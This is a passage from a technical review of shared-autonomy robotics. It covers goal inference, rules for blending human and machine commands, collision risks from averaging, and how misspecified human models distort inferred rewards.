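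Formally, Javdani and colleagues treat the goal as a hidden part of the state. This turns the task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. An exact solution would have to consider everything the machine might learn from the user's future commands, and for a robot arm that is too much to compute. They use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the goal will become known right after the next action. The machine then chooses the action a that minimises

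Σ_g p(g) · C_g(s, a),

where C_g(s, a) is the cost of taking action a and then completing the task with goal g known. Each C_g is the answer to an ordinary planning problem with one goal.

The approximation assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, so the machine never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues see this as an advantage because the machine will not push against users to see how they react. The method helps less in some positions, such as when the arm is directly between the two cups. No movement then helps with both, so the machine has to wait for the user to show a preference.

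In user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input with the new method than with one that waited to predict the goal, both in a simple grasping task and in a harder feeding task. They preferred the new method in the feeding task, and commented that its early help with turning the fork and bringing it near the food was the most useful. They showed no significant preference in the grasping task. Jain adds that, in earlier comparisons, users tended to prefer a simple blend of commands to a POMDP-based method and found the blend easier to learn.

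The researchers also tried the idea on a gift-wrapping task in which person and robot moved separately. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot, but the results for total time were mixed. Once a conventional system had settled on a goal, it could use a better motion planner and move faster. All of these results assume that the person has one fixed goal and does not change how they steer in response to the help.

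### Letting uncertainty set the amount of help

Other designers use the belief to set the level of autonomy. Genua and colleagues calculate its entropy, scaled so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means one goal is certain. They use the entropy as the weight on following the operator's joystick, and one minus the entropy as the weight on moving towards the likely goals. In the two-goal example, a belief of 65% gives the joystick a weight of 0.94, while a belief of 84% gives it 0.63. Overconfidence that raised the belief from 65% to 84% would therefore increase the weight on moving towards the goals about sixfold, from 0.06 to 0.37.

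The system estimates the operator's goal from their gaze as well as their movement. An eye tracker records where on the screen the operator is looking, and the software discards rapid eye movements and keeps only fixations of at least a tenth of a second. Twenty people, averaging 22 years old, used the system to lift three items in a set order from a box with six known goals. The system took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence.

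Participants needed 4.4 seconds per item with the new system, compared with 11.2 seconds with a second system that helped only near a target named in advance. A third system, which weighed all the objects by distance, took 24.7 seconds and often pulled towards the wrong object. Yet participants did not rate the new system significantly higher than the second on any question. On a seven-point scale, their sense of control averaged 5.65 with the new system and 5.80 with the second.

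Genua and colleagues have not yet compared their method with a version that uses movement alone, so the study does not show how much gaze contributed. The update multiplies the evidence from gaze by the evidence from the joystick, which is correct only if the two are independent once the goal is known. People tend to look where they are steering, so the machine may count the same evidence twice and become too confident. Jain and Argall make a similar assumption about commands and distances.

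*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a system that learns how much to help instead of using a fixed formula. A neural network takes in the whole belief, the state and information such as the distance to obstacles, and outputs the machine's share of control, 1 − b. The researchers first fit the belief to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. On 194 other movements, it identified the right goal 75% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91% after half. They then trained the belief and the network together by reinforcement learning with a simulated user, so that success or failure at the task adjusted both.

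In tests by Farhadi and colleagues, the success rate was 81.5% when they froze the belief after the initial fit and trained only the rest, and 94.9% when they started from the same fit and continued to train both parts jointly. They observed that even a well-calibrated belief could lead the machine to mistime its interventions, for example by backing off in a narrow passage where the user needed help.

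In the cup example, calibrated probabilities were enough because the calculation accounted separately for how bad a wrong turn would be. BRACE has to learn the consequences of its actions by trial and error, and joint training lets it adjust the probabilities to make up for errors elsewhere. The resulting belief may work well inside this controller but no longer match how often each goal is right. An engineer should check its calibration again before using it for anything else, such as a safety calculation.

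Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor past obstacles with a game controller, in 4,320 trials across five conditions:

| Type of help | Success rate | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.4 |
| User sets the machine's share | 86.8% | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without an explicit belief | 89.8% | 5.6 |
| Machine steps in only when it rates its own action as better | 92.5% | 5.1 |
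| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 |

The machine's share of control began at about 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Satisfaction was high, although a few participants still preferred to steer unaided. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to the display, which showed the goal BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping. The robot-arm tests used simulated arms and simulated users, so the evidence from people covers only the cursor task.

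Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best amount of help decreases as the goal becomes less certain and increases as obstacles make the task harder. The proof assumes that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. This assumption fails when one action serves every goal equally well, so uncertainty is then no reason to help less. That is why the machine in the cup example should move forward even when both cups are equally likely.

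### Finding the goals at run time

All of these methods start from a list of candidate goals. Somebody has to supply the list, and in a kitchen it changes whenever a person moves something. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents VOSA, a system that lets the robot compile the list itself. A camera on the robot's wrist records colour and depth. Standard image-recognition software counts the objects in view, and a clustering algorithm divides the depth points into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a candidate goal.

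VOSA then gives each candidate a confidence score, weighted 30% on how well the user's command points towards it and 70% on how close it is. The score is simpler than a Bayesian belief because it doesn't use earlier commands. The designers chose the weights in a small pilot study, so the score can't be assumed to be a calibrated probability.

Eighteen people from a university campus compared VOSA with unaided joystick control and with an otherwise identical system that relied on a list prepared in advance. They used the three in random order, without knowing which was which. In the first task, they moved two objects onto pedestals, and the prepared list was perfect. VOSA was significantly faster than unaided control and within about 8 seconds (10.5%) of the system with the list.

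In the second task, the object participants had to grasp stood behind two others and was not on the prepared list. The system with the list did worse than no help, and nobody preferred it. VOSA was significantly faster and needed less input. In the third task, someone kept unloading bottles onto a table while the participant shelved them. VOSA had no significant advantage in time or effort in this task, although participants rated it as more helpful.

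Most participants preferred VOSA in the second and third tasks, but 38% preferred no help in the second. Three of the 18 preferred unaided control in every task, including the first, where the help was close to ideal. These three also pushed the joystick harder than average throughout.

The system depends on the software counting objects correctly, which poor lighting can prevent. Belsare and colleagues also told the robot in advance where objects could go, so it discovered only what the user might pick up. A goal that is not a visible object, such as wiping the table, would not appear on its list of possible goals.

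### Making goals easier to tell apart

Two cups close together in the same direction are hard to distinguish however good the inference is, because the user gives nearly the same commands for both. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore rearrange the objects. They compare goals by the length of the path so far plus the remaining distance to each object. The margin between the true goal and a rival is

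margin = λ × (cost if the rival is the goal − cost if the true goal is the goal),

which is the logarithm of the odds between them when all goals start out equally likely. A positive margin means that the true goal ranks above the rival. Noise in the user's steering makes the margin vary, and Tung and colleagues approximate this variation by a normal distribution.

To make the top-ranked goal correct with at least 95% probability, they divide the permitted 5% error equally among the rival goals. With one rival, the average margin must be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero. With seven, each may cause an error only 0.7% of the time, and the requirement rises to 2.45. A search program tries many layouts and keeps the one whose worst pair of goals exceeds the requirement by the most.

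Changing λ multiplies the margin and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it does not affect whether a layout meets the requirement. The guarantee therefore covers which goal is ranked most probable, but does not ensure that the goal's probability is calibrated. The robot commits to a goal when that goal's probability reaches 90%, and λ does affect when this happens.

Tung and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six tabletop scenes, each with 30 random layouts for comparison. In the five scenes with two to five candidate objects, the optimised layout led to the right goal every time, while random layouts averaged between 88% and 100%. The optimised layout did not always speed up the inference. In one scene with three candidates, the robot took 9.4 seconds to infer the goal with the optimised layout and 6.9 seconds with random ones.

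With eight objects, the search found no layout that met the requirement, so the guarantee does not apply. The paper gives conflicting accuracies for the optimised layout in this scene, 54% in its results table and 97% in the text. The optimised layouts separate similar things that people would naturally keep together, such as different kinds of tea. Tung and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real robot but have not yet run a user study.

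The guarantee assumes that the user has a fixed goal from a known list and heads straight for it, apart from random noise. This poorly describes someone with a sip-and-puff interface, who in Jain's study could move the arm along only one dimension at a time. Such a user might move the arm all the way forward before moving it left, and the forward movement would point towards the wrong object even without noise.

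## How are the two commands combined, and when is the result unsafe?

Once the machine has inferred a likely goal, it can compute its own command, but it needs a rule for merging that command with the person's. In their survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) counted the rules used in 195 papers from three general robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Blending the two inputs appeared in 32 papers, reinforcement learning in 20, trading control back and forth in 12 and generative models in 10. Some papers fall into more than one class.

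### Switching and averaging

Under switching, where the human weight b is always 0 or 1, the device carries out either the machine's command u_M or the person's command u_H. Averaging lets both act at once:

u = b · u_H + (1 − b) · u_M.

If the person steers a robot hand 10 cm to the left of a cup and the machine aims at the cup, b = 0.5 brings the hand to within 5 cm of it.

Dragan and Srinivasa call this rule policy blending in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), they showed that many older methods are versions of it, including force fields that push a robot away from obstacles and "virtual fixtures" that hold it to a path. In their scheme, u_M is the machine's prediction of what the person wants, and b can change over time. They recommend giving the machine more weight when it is more confident in its prediction.

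Averaging the two commands can stall a device. If the person pushes left and the machine pushes right equally hard, the device doesn't move when b = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can always get out of such a stall by changing their command, except in contrived cases, such as a machine that exactly cancels everything the person tries. Their theorem doesn't address collisions.

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how much control the machine should take. Eight students moved their own arms to steer a robot arm towards the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, the machine's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached 100%. In the aggressive mode, the machine took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer on average when the machine predicted the wrong object. They estimated that aggressive help saves time overall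 only if the prediction is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, though eight people are too few to make that figure precise.

### Mixing probabilities

Some commands have no sensible average, so Jansen, Cubuktepe and their colleagues mix the two strategies instead. In each state s, the combined strategy gives action α the probability

σ_C(s, α) = b(s) · σ_H(s, α) + (1 − b(s)) · σ_M(s, α),

where σ_H is the learned human strategy and σ_M the assistance strategy. If the person would go left with probability 0.8 and the machine with probability 0.3, b = 0.5 gives 0.55. The device still carries out one whole action, so a "left" and a "right" never turn into "straight ahead". The result is the same as tossing a biased coin at every step to decide whose strategy picks the next action.

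### Letting a learned model choose

A neural network can also take in the person's command and produce the action directly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with no list of goals and no model of the person. Their network learns by trial and error to estimate Q(a), the future reward from taking action a, given the current state and the person's command. Because the command is one of the inputs, the network can learn what it reveals about a goal that the machine cannot see. The machine then takes the action most similar to the person's command among those that satisfy

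Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q_max − Q_min).

Here Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions, and τ is the machine's tolerance for poor commands. At τ = 0 the machine always takes the best action, and at τ = 1 it always obeys the person. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 7 and 2, and τ = 0.6. The cut-off is then 5.2. If the person commands the second action, the machine carries it out, but if they command the third, the machine substitutes whichever of the other two is more similar to it.

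Twelve people used the system to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down at a marked site. The machine had no information about where the site was. With its help, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often. The pairs also landed successfully more often than the machine alone, but they crashed more often. Four people then flew a real drone. In these flights, Reddy and colleagues set τ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so control switched between the person and the machine.

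Later work used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied them to shared control in *To the Noise and Back*. As Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Assistron*, it begins by blurring the person's command:

a_start = (1 − γ) · u_H + γ · ε,

where ε is random noise. The model then removes the noise, which pulls the command towards the kinds of action it has learned. At γ = 0 the person's command goes through unchanged, and at γ = 1 the machine ignores it.

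### How two safe paths can average into a crash

Suppose a wheelchair approaches an obstacle that extends 0.5 m to either side of centre. The person plans to pass 1 m to the left, at position −1, and the machine plans to pass 1 m to the right, at +1. Both paths are safe. Their weighted average, with weight b on the person's plan, passes at 1 − 2b, so the chair hits the obstacle for any b between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range the machine overrides the person's safe choice, and above it the person gets little help.

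In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) argues that averaging goes wrong because it uses only one plan from each party. The machine's highest-ranked path may be on the right, but it has usually also found a path on the left that is nearly as good, and averaging discards that information.

His alternative keeps all the plans and looks for the combination that fits together best. Let h be the person's future path, f the device's path and e the paths of other people and moving obstacles. Given everything observed so far, the probability of a combination is

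p(h, f, e) ∝ ψ(h, f) · p(h) · p(f, e).

The last factor is high for safe, efficient paths. The factor ψ(h, f) = exp(−(h − f)² / 2κ) is largest when the person and device agree, and a smaller κ makes it fall faster as they diverge. The device follows the f from the most probable combination.

Trautman proved that averaging the two commands is a special case of choosing the most probable path. If the person's path is exactly what their current command indicates, and the machine has one plan f̄ with a bell-shaped spread of variance v around it, the most probable path is the average b · h + (1 − b) · f̄, with b = v / (v + κ). A second theorem shows that when either party has several plans, the average is generally not the most probable path.

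In the wheelchair example, suppose the machine gives a probability of 60% to passing at +1 and 40% to passing at −0.8. Let v be 0.04 and κ be 0.36. Each plan's score is its probability multiplied by exp(−d² / 2(v + κ)), where d is its distance from the person's path:

| Machine's plan | Probability | Distance from the person's path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the right, at +1 | 0.6 | 2 m | 0.004 |
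| Pass on the left, at −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 m | 0.38 |

The machine selects the left plan by a wide margin, although it rated the right plan slightly higher before taking the person into account. The chair passes at −0.82, well clear of the obstacle.

Trautman also objects that many systems count the same evidence twice. They infer the person's goal from the joystick, plan a path to that goal, and then average the path with the same joystick commands.

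The alternative requires probability models of what the person, the device and everyone nearby will do, and a way to search through their combinations, which is much more to specify than a weight. If the machine's model has no safe plan on the left, the method can't choose one. Trautman calls the method optimal, but he means optimal under the joint probability he defined, which may not match what a user cares about. The 2015 paper reports no experiments.

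### What defenders of blending can reply

In blending, the machine's plan need not be independent of the person's. Dragan and Srinivasa predict the person's plan from how the person has been moving. If the machine detects the chair drifting left, it can plan a left path too, and the average of two similar left paths is safe. Trautman accepts that averaging works when the two plans are close together. But the machine has to predict the person's route, not just their goal, because both ways around the obstacle lead to the same place.

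People also watch what the device does. When the robot arm in Dragan and Srinivasa's study headed for the wrong object, users quickly pushed against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. A wheelchair user may have time to make this kind of correction, but a driver on a motorway may not.

The most direct reply is to add a safety filter, which blocks unsafe commands. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman considers a simple version that ignores the person whenever their command looks dangerous. He imagines a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. Its operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The filter detects people in the way and blocks the command. A car with such a filter might never merge into heavy traffic, even when its driver has made eye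 contact with someone willing to let them in. Trautman's method keeps considering unlikely paths, so it can follow the person through the gap. It would still ignore a startled driver who jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic, because none of the machine's planned paths go there.

These are thought experiments, and they assume the machine's probabilities are accurate. The method distinguishes an insightful driver from a startled one only by the probability the machine had already assigned to the driver's path. If the machine assigns too high a probability to a dangerous path, the method may follow the startled driver. If the machine assigns zero probability to a real gap in the traffic, the method will ignore the insightful driver.

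Blending is also simple and, as Jain reports, easy for users to learn. Still, neither simplicity nor a watchful user removes the left–right problem.

### Mixing probabilities does not remove the danger

Mixing probabilities can still be unsafe, even though the device always carries out a real action and never an average. In a small invented example, a device makes two choices in a row, left or right each time, and crashes if the second choice differs from the first. The person always goes left and the machine always goes right, so neither would crash alone. If their probabilities are mixed at each choice, the device can go left and then right, and crash.

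With a fixed human weight b, the combined strategy goes left with probability b at each step. It crashes by going left and then right, with probability b(1 − b), or right and then left, with the same probability. The total is

2b(1 − b).

| Human weight b | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 (machine alone) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 (person alone) | 0 |

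Sharing control equally is the worst option. To keep the crash risk at or below 10%, b has to be under about 0.053 or over about 0.947, which leaves almost no sharing. The risk also grows with the number of choices. If the device has to stay on one side for five steps in a row, it crashes 41% of the time even at b = 0.9.

Two strategies can each be safe because they are consistent, but mixing them at every step destroys that consistency. In a task with only one choice, the mixture's risk would be the weighted average of the two separate risks, which is zero here. With two choices, the probabilities multiply, and the mixture can produce a pair of choices that neither party would make alone.

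Letting b depend on the state solves the problem in this example. The device can use b = 0.5 for the first choice, then b = 1 if it went left and b = 0 if it went right. The strategy that made the first choice then also makes the second, so the device never crashes. Finding such weights is harder in a realistic task, and designers have to choose them so that the combined strategy as a whole meets the specification. The example assumes that the person keeps going left even after the device has gone right, as a memoryless learned strategy might predict, but a real person would probably notice and adapt.

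### Steering large pretrained robot models

Since about 2025, researchers have combined people's commands with vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the grape in the drawer", and output movements for a robot. They can attempt many tasks without special training but often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places.

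In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of correcting such a model. In all three, the robot acts alone while the joystick is idle. When the person moves it, the takeover rule sets b to 1 and equal blending sets it to 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

b = 1 / (1 + exp(6 · cos θ)).

If the person and the robot push the same way, b is about 0.002 and the robot leads. If they push in opposite directions, b is about 0.998 and the person leads.

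Fourteen people without disabilities tried the rules on two simulated tasks, and thirteen of them also used a real robot arm for two more. Success rates were:

| Control | Simulated tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

With help, people steered for less than half the time. On the real robot, all three rules did significantly better than the person alone, but in simulation only blending by agreement did. Equal blending did not help in simulation, where one task required the person to push directly against the robot for a long time. The table shows that plain switching can perform about as well as averaging, but it doesn't establish which rule is best because Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the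 three were significant.

Blending by agreement doesn't solve the left–right problem either. If the person veers 45 degrees to the left of an obstacle and the robot veers 45 degrees to the right, their commands are at right angles, so the formula gives b = 0.5 and the average heads straight for the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both blending rules can cause collisions in this way, but note that the person can get almost full control by steering directly against the robot.

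A man with quadriplegia who is highly experienced with robot arms tested the same system at home, steering with his shoulders. On the real robot, he succeeded equally often with and without help and finished about 15% faster with it. However, he rated the workload higher with every form of help and ranked unaided control first.

Assistron, the system by Song and colleagues, combines switching with a rule much like Trautman's. The robot moves by itself until a detector in its wrist camera finds that it is about to grasp or release something, which is when these models fail most. It then asks the person to take part. During this phase, the system treats the person's command as evidence about the right action:

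p(a | u_H) ∝ p(u_H | a) · p(a).

Here p(a) is the VLA's distribution over short stretches of movement, and p(u_H | a) is a bell curve that is highest when the person's command matches the action. A narrower curve gives the person more influence. The VLA generates each movement by gradually refining random noise, and Assistron nudges each step towards the person's command.

Seventeen novices used Assistron to open a drawer, put away a grape and an avocado, and stand a pen and a tube of toothpaste in cups. On average, they completed 91.3% of these subtasks with Assistron, compared with 96.3% by joystick alone and 13.7% when the robot only followed spoken instructions. Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick, taking 325 seconds compared with 306. However, people using Assistron were active for only 56.5% of the time and reported significantly less mental and physical work, but they trusted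 it less than the joystick.

In a separate test with the grape and drawer, Assistron's rule produced significantly shorter paths than a weighted average did. Song and colleagues also tried the diffusion method on the same VLA, but the arm moved jerkily. This VLA generates 32 numbers for each step, but the robot uses only eight. The person's command supplies those eight, and filling the other 24 with noise disrupted the model. The result shows that the diffusion method fits this VLA poorly, which isn't evidence against the method in general.

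Assistron, like Trautman's method, requires the person's correction to be possible under the robot's model. If it isn't, the correction and the model will conflict. Song and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest handing full control to the person in that case. They have not yet tested Assistron with people who have motor impairments.

### Combining intentions instead of paths

Another way to avoid bad averages is to combine the two parties' plans before turning them into movements. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang et al., 2021) does this for a wheelchair. The system merges human and machine input when it picks the next nearby point to head for, instead of merging motor commands. In a user study, people found it more satisfying than policy blending, and it responded better to their commands.

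*SAFe-Copilot*, by Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025), goes further by working with plans described in words. When a driver brakes or steers, the system turns the car's planned path into a label such as "stop" or "drive forward", and the driver's actions into phrases such as "strong braking". OpenAI's o3 model uses these descriptions and three recent camera images to infer what the driver is trying to do, then picks the driver's plan or the car's, or proposes a mixture. Ordinary planning software turns the answer into a path. Because "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" remain separate options, the system need not steer between them.

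Nguyen and colleagues tested the system's choices with a simulated driver who proposed the correct plan 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system never rejected a correct plan from the driver, and its choices were right in 100%, 93% and 90% of cases respectively. With the least reliable driver, one in five of the plans it accepted from the driver was wrong. In an online survey covering 40 scenarios, 38 people agreed with the system's choice 92% of the time.

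In 180 simulated driving scenarios, adding the system and human input to a self-driving program cut the collision rate from 46% to 39% and raised route completion from 66% to 74%. Because the comparison was only with the self-driving program alone, it doesn't show whether combining descriptions works better than averaging paths or letting the person drive. Nguyen and colleagues did not run extensive tests with people driving live. The system also doesn't check that the plan it chooses is safe, so a language model that misreads the scene could choose a coherent plan that ends in a crash.

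## What goes wrong when the learned strategy misreads the person?

Every rule for combining commands depends on what the machine has learned about the person, which can be wrong. The person may misunderstand how the device moves, want something that isn't on the machine's list of goals, or have fewer options than the machine assumes. The device may also reach states that the recordings don't cover. In each case, the machine can infer a plausible but false explanation of the person's commands.

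### Four causes of error

People often misjudge how a device moves. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. A machine that assumes the players understand the physics would tend to infer a target too close to the crash site.

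A goal can also be missing from the machine's list. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, asked people to steer a simulated robot arm to a spot the robot had no record of. The path passed close to a listed goal, so a conventional blending system took control and pulled the arm there, and users had to fight it. When the task was to pour from a cup, the same system pushed some users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring at all.

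The person may have had less choice than the machine assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. A wheelchair user who can't manage a tight left turn may always take a longer route, and a machine that assumes they could make the turn will infer that they enjoy the longer route.

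Suppose a user has always passed the kitchen table on the left, and one day the assistance steers the wheelchair past it on the right. The recordings of the user's driving contain no commands from that side, so if a model imitates them, its prediction of what the user will do next is only a guess.

### How small imitation errors build up

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how quickly errors can accumulate when a strategy learned by imitation steers a device. Suppose the strategy picks a wrong command with probability ε at each step while the device is in familiar states and, in the worst case, gets every command wrong after the first mistake. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong commands can then grow with the square of T, up to a limit of εT². With ε = 0.01, the averages are:

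| Steps in the task | Wrong commands if the strategy recovers at once | Wrong commands if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

In shared control, the learned human strategy usually stands in for the person in a simulation instead of driving the real device, but errors build up there in the same way. This may partly explain why, in the study by Sha and colleagues, an assistant trained with a cloned user made that user perform worse.

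In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger as a remedy. The learned strategy steers, an expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches, and the engineers add these answers to the data and retrain the strategy. The data then cover the states that the strategy leads to. If recovering from a mistake adds only a limited amount of error, the total error grows only in proportion to T. Shared control makes such data easy to collect, because the person keeps giving commands while the machine takes the device into new states. However, assisted recordings may not show how the person steers alone.

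Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that plain imitation trained with log-loss can also keep the growth proportional to T, without asking the expert further questions. The result applies to deterministic strategies that stay the same throughout the task, which don't describe a tired or inconsistent user well.

### When the assumed options are wrong

Freedman and colleagues tested in simulation which mistakes about a person's options do the most damage. A simulated person chose the best available route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred the person's rewards from that one choice. The researchers varied the routes the person had and the routes the robot assumed they had, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch.

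The median loss of reward was zero for every type of mismatch, so a mismatch often did no harm. The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best route and also left out some of the routes they did have. The average loss was then 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. When the robot's set included all the person's real routes plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23.

In one example from Freedman and colleagues, a person has two bad routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the person could also have taken several better routes, but its list of options omits the worse route the person rejected. The person seems to have chosen the worst option, so the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a longer list is more likely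 to include the bad alternatives the person turned down. Their simulations used mostly random sets of routes, so the results don't show how often such errors would occur with real users.

### How far can a wrong model distort the inferred reward?

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong rewards or completely wrong ones. Hong and colleagues prove that both can happen. They measure the error of the model in a state s by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

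KL = Σ_α σ*(s, α) · ln [σ*(s, α) / σ̃(s, α)],

where σ* is the person's real strategy and σ̃ is the machine's model of it. This is the extra log-loss from predicting the person's commands with the model instead of the real strategy. If a user goes left 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the KL divergence is about 0.02.

Their negative result applies when commands vary continuously, like the angle of a joystick. Take any recordings, any assumed model and any limit on the KL divergence, however small. There is always a possible person who stays within the limit in every state, and whose most likely commands are exactly the recorded ones, but whose real reward parameters are very far from those the machine infers. The gap can be about half the width of the whole range of parameters. (The theorem as printed gives a larger gap, which is impossible if the inferred value lies in the middle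 of the range, but the proof supports this one.)

The proof relies on a very odd hypothetical user, who wants to go right but favours a few narrow ranges of joystick angles that point left. The ranges are so narrow that the habit barely changes the user's overall behaviour, so the KL divergence is tiny. But if the recorded commands all happen to fall within those ranges, the machine will infer that the user wants to go left. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the habit has to coincide with the recorded commands.

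Their positive result is that, under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The average on the left is over the recordings the person might have produced, and the one on the right over the states they visit. The condition requires the logarithm of each command's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The logarithm then has at most one peak, and a small error in the model can't move the best-fitting parameters far.

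For a choice between two commands whose rewards differ by θ, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. If p stays between 10% and 90%, c = 0.09. A KL divergence of 0.02 then limits the squared error in θ to 0.44, so the error in θ is at most about 0.67. For comparison, a model whose constant bias turns 70% into 60% gets θ wrong by 0.44. Because the bound is on the squared error, engineers have to cut the KL divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error in θ.

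The condition fails if a command is right for low values of a parameter, wrong for intermediate ones and right again for high ones. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which "up" is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition also fails when the recordings can't determine the costs, because the curve is then flat in some direction, as in the earlier example of the two routes.

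Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for people with false beliefs about how the device moves, but this bound is very loose. Their grid experiments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 2%. With those figures, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the believed transition probabilities.

The experiments were more encouraging. In three simulated grids, the machine inferred how much a simulated person valued a distant goal compared with a nearer stopping place. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or was too short-sighted. The error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the machine inferred the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning.

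For the test with human data, the researchers trained a behaviour-cloned model on recordings of the ten players and treated it as the real person. As they moved the machine's assumed model in stages from a near-perfect pilot towards the clone, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. These results are a good sign for simple problems, but in each test the machine had to infer only a single number.

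### Why another analysis is more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank all possible strategies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters a lot without changing what the person prefers, and a very small reward and its negative are close together but express opposite preferences.

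They prove that, by this measure, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible if the machine is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the person thinks actions change the state. They also show that assuming noisy rationality doesn't guarantee that a small change in the observed behaviour will cause only a small reward error.

An example with three rooms explains the result for discounting. A user can go from the hall to the kitchen directly or through the living room. A reward function can add a bonus of 0.9x for entering the living room and a penalty of x for going on from there to the kitchen. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty is worth 0.9x in the hall, so it cancels the bonus and x doesn't affect their behaviour. A machine that assumes 0.9 therefore can't tell apart reward functions with different values of x. But if the user's real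 factor is 0.89, the detour gains 0.01x. When x is 1,000, the gain is 10, which could easily outweigh everything else the user cares about.

Mistakes about movement can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose two users believe that the command "right" moves the chair straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The first user gets a reward of 1 from each of these moves. The second gets −1 from moving straight right and 2 from each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, both users give the same commands. But if "right" actually moves the chair straight right, the first user would be happy with the result and the second would be better off going left.

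The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward function, so one contrived pair rules it out. Hardly anyone would place a huge value on entering the living room and an almost equal penalty on leaving it, as in their example. Hong and colleagues let only one number vary in their experiments, which excludes such cases. Their theorem also assumes that a single set of parameters fits best. Skalse and Abate reply that this is false in most real problems and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

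Skalse and Abate accept that considering only plausible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the plausible rewards include the true one. Hong and colleagues' work is therefore somewhat reassuring for an engineer who only needs to know which of three cups a user wants. The pessimistic result matters more to someone who learns a flexible reward function from recordings and plans to use it in a different room.

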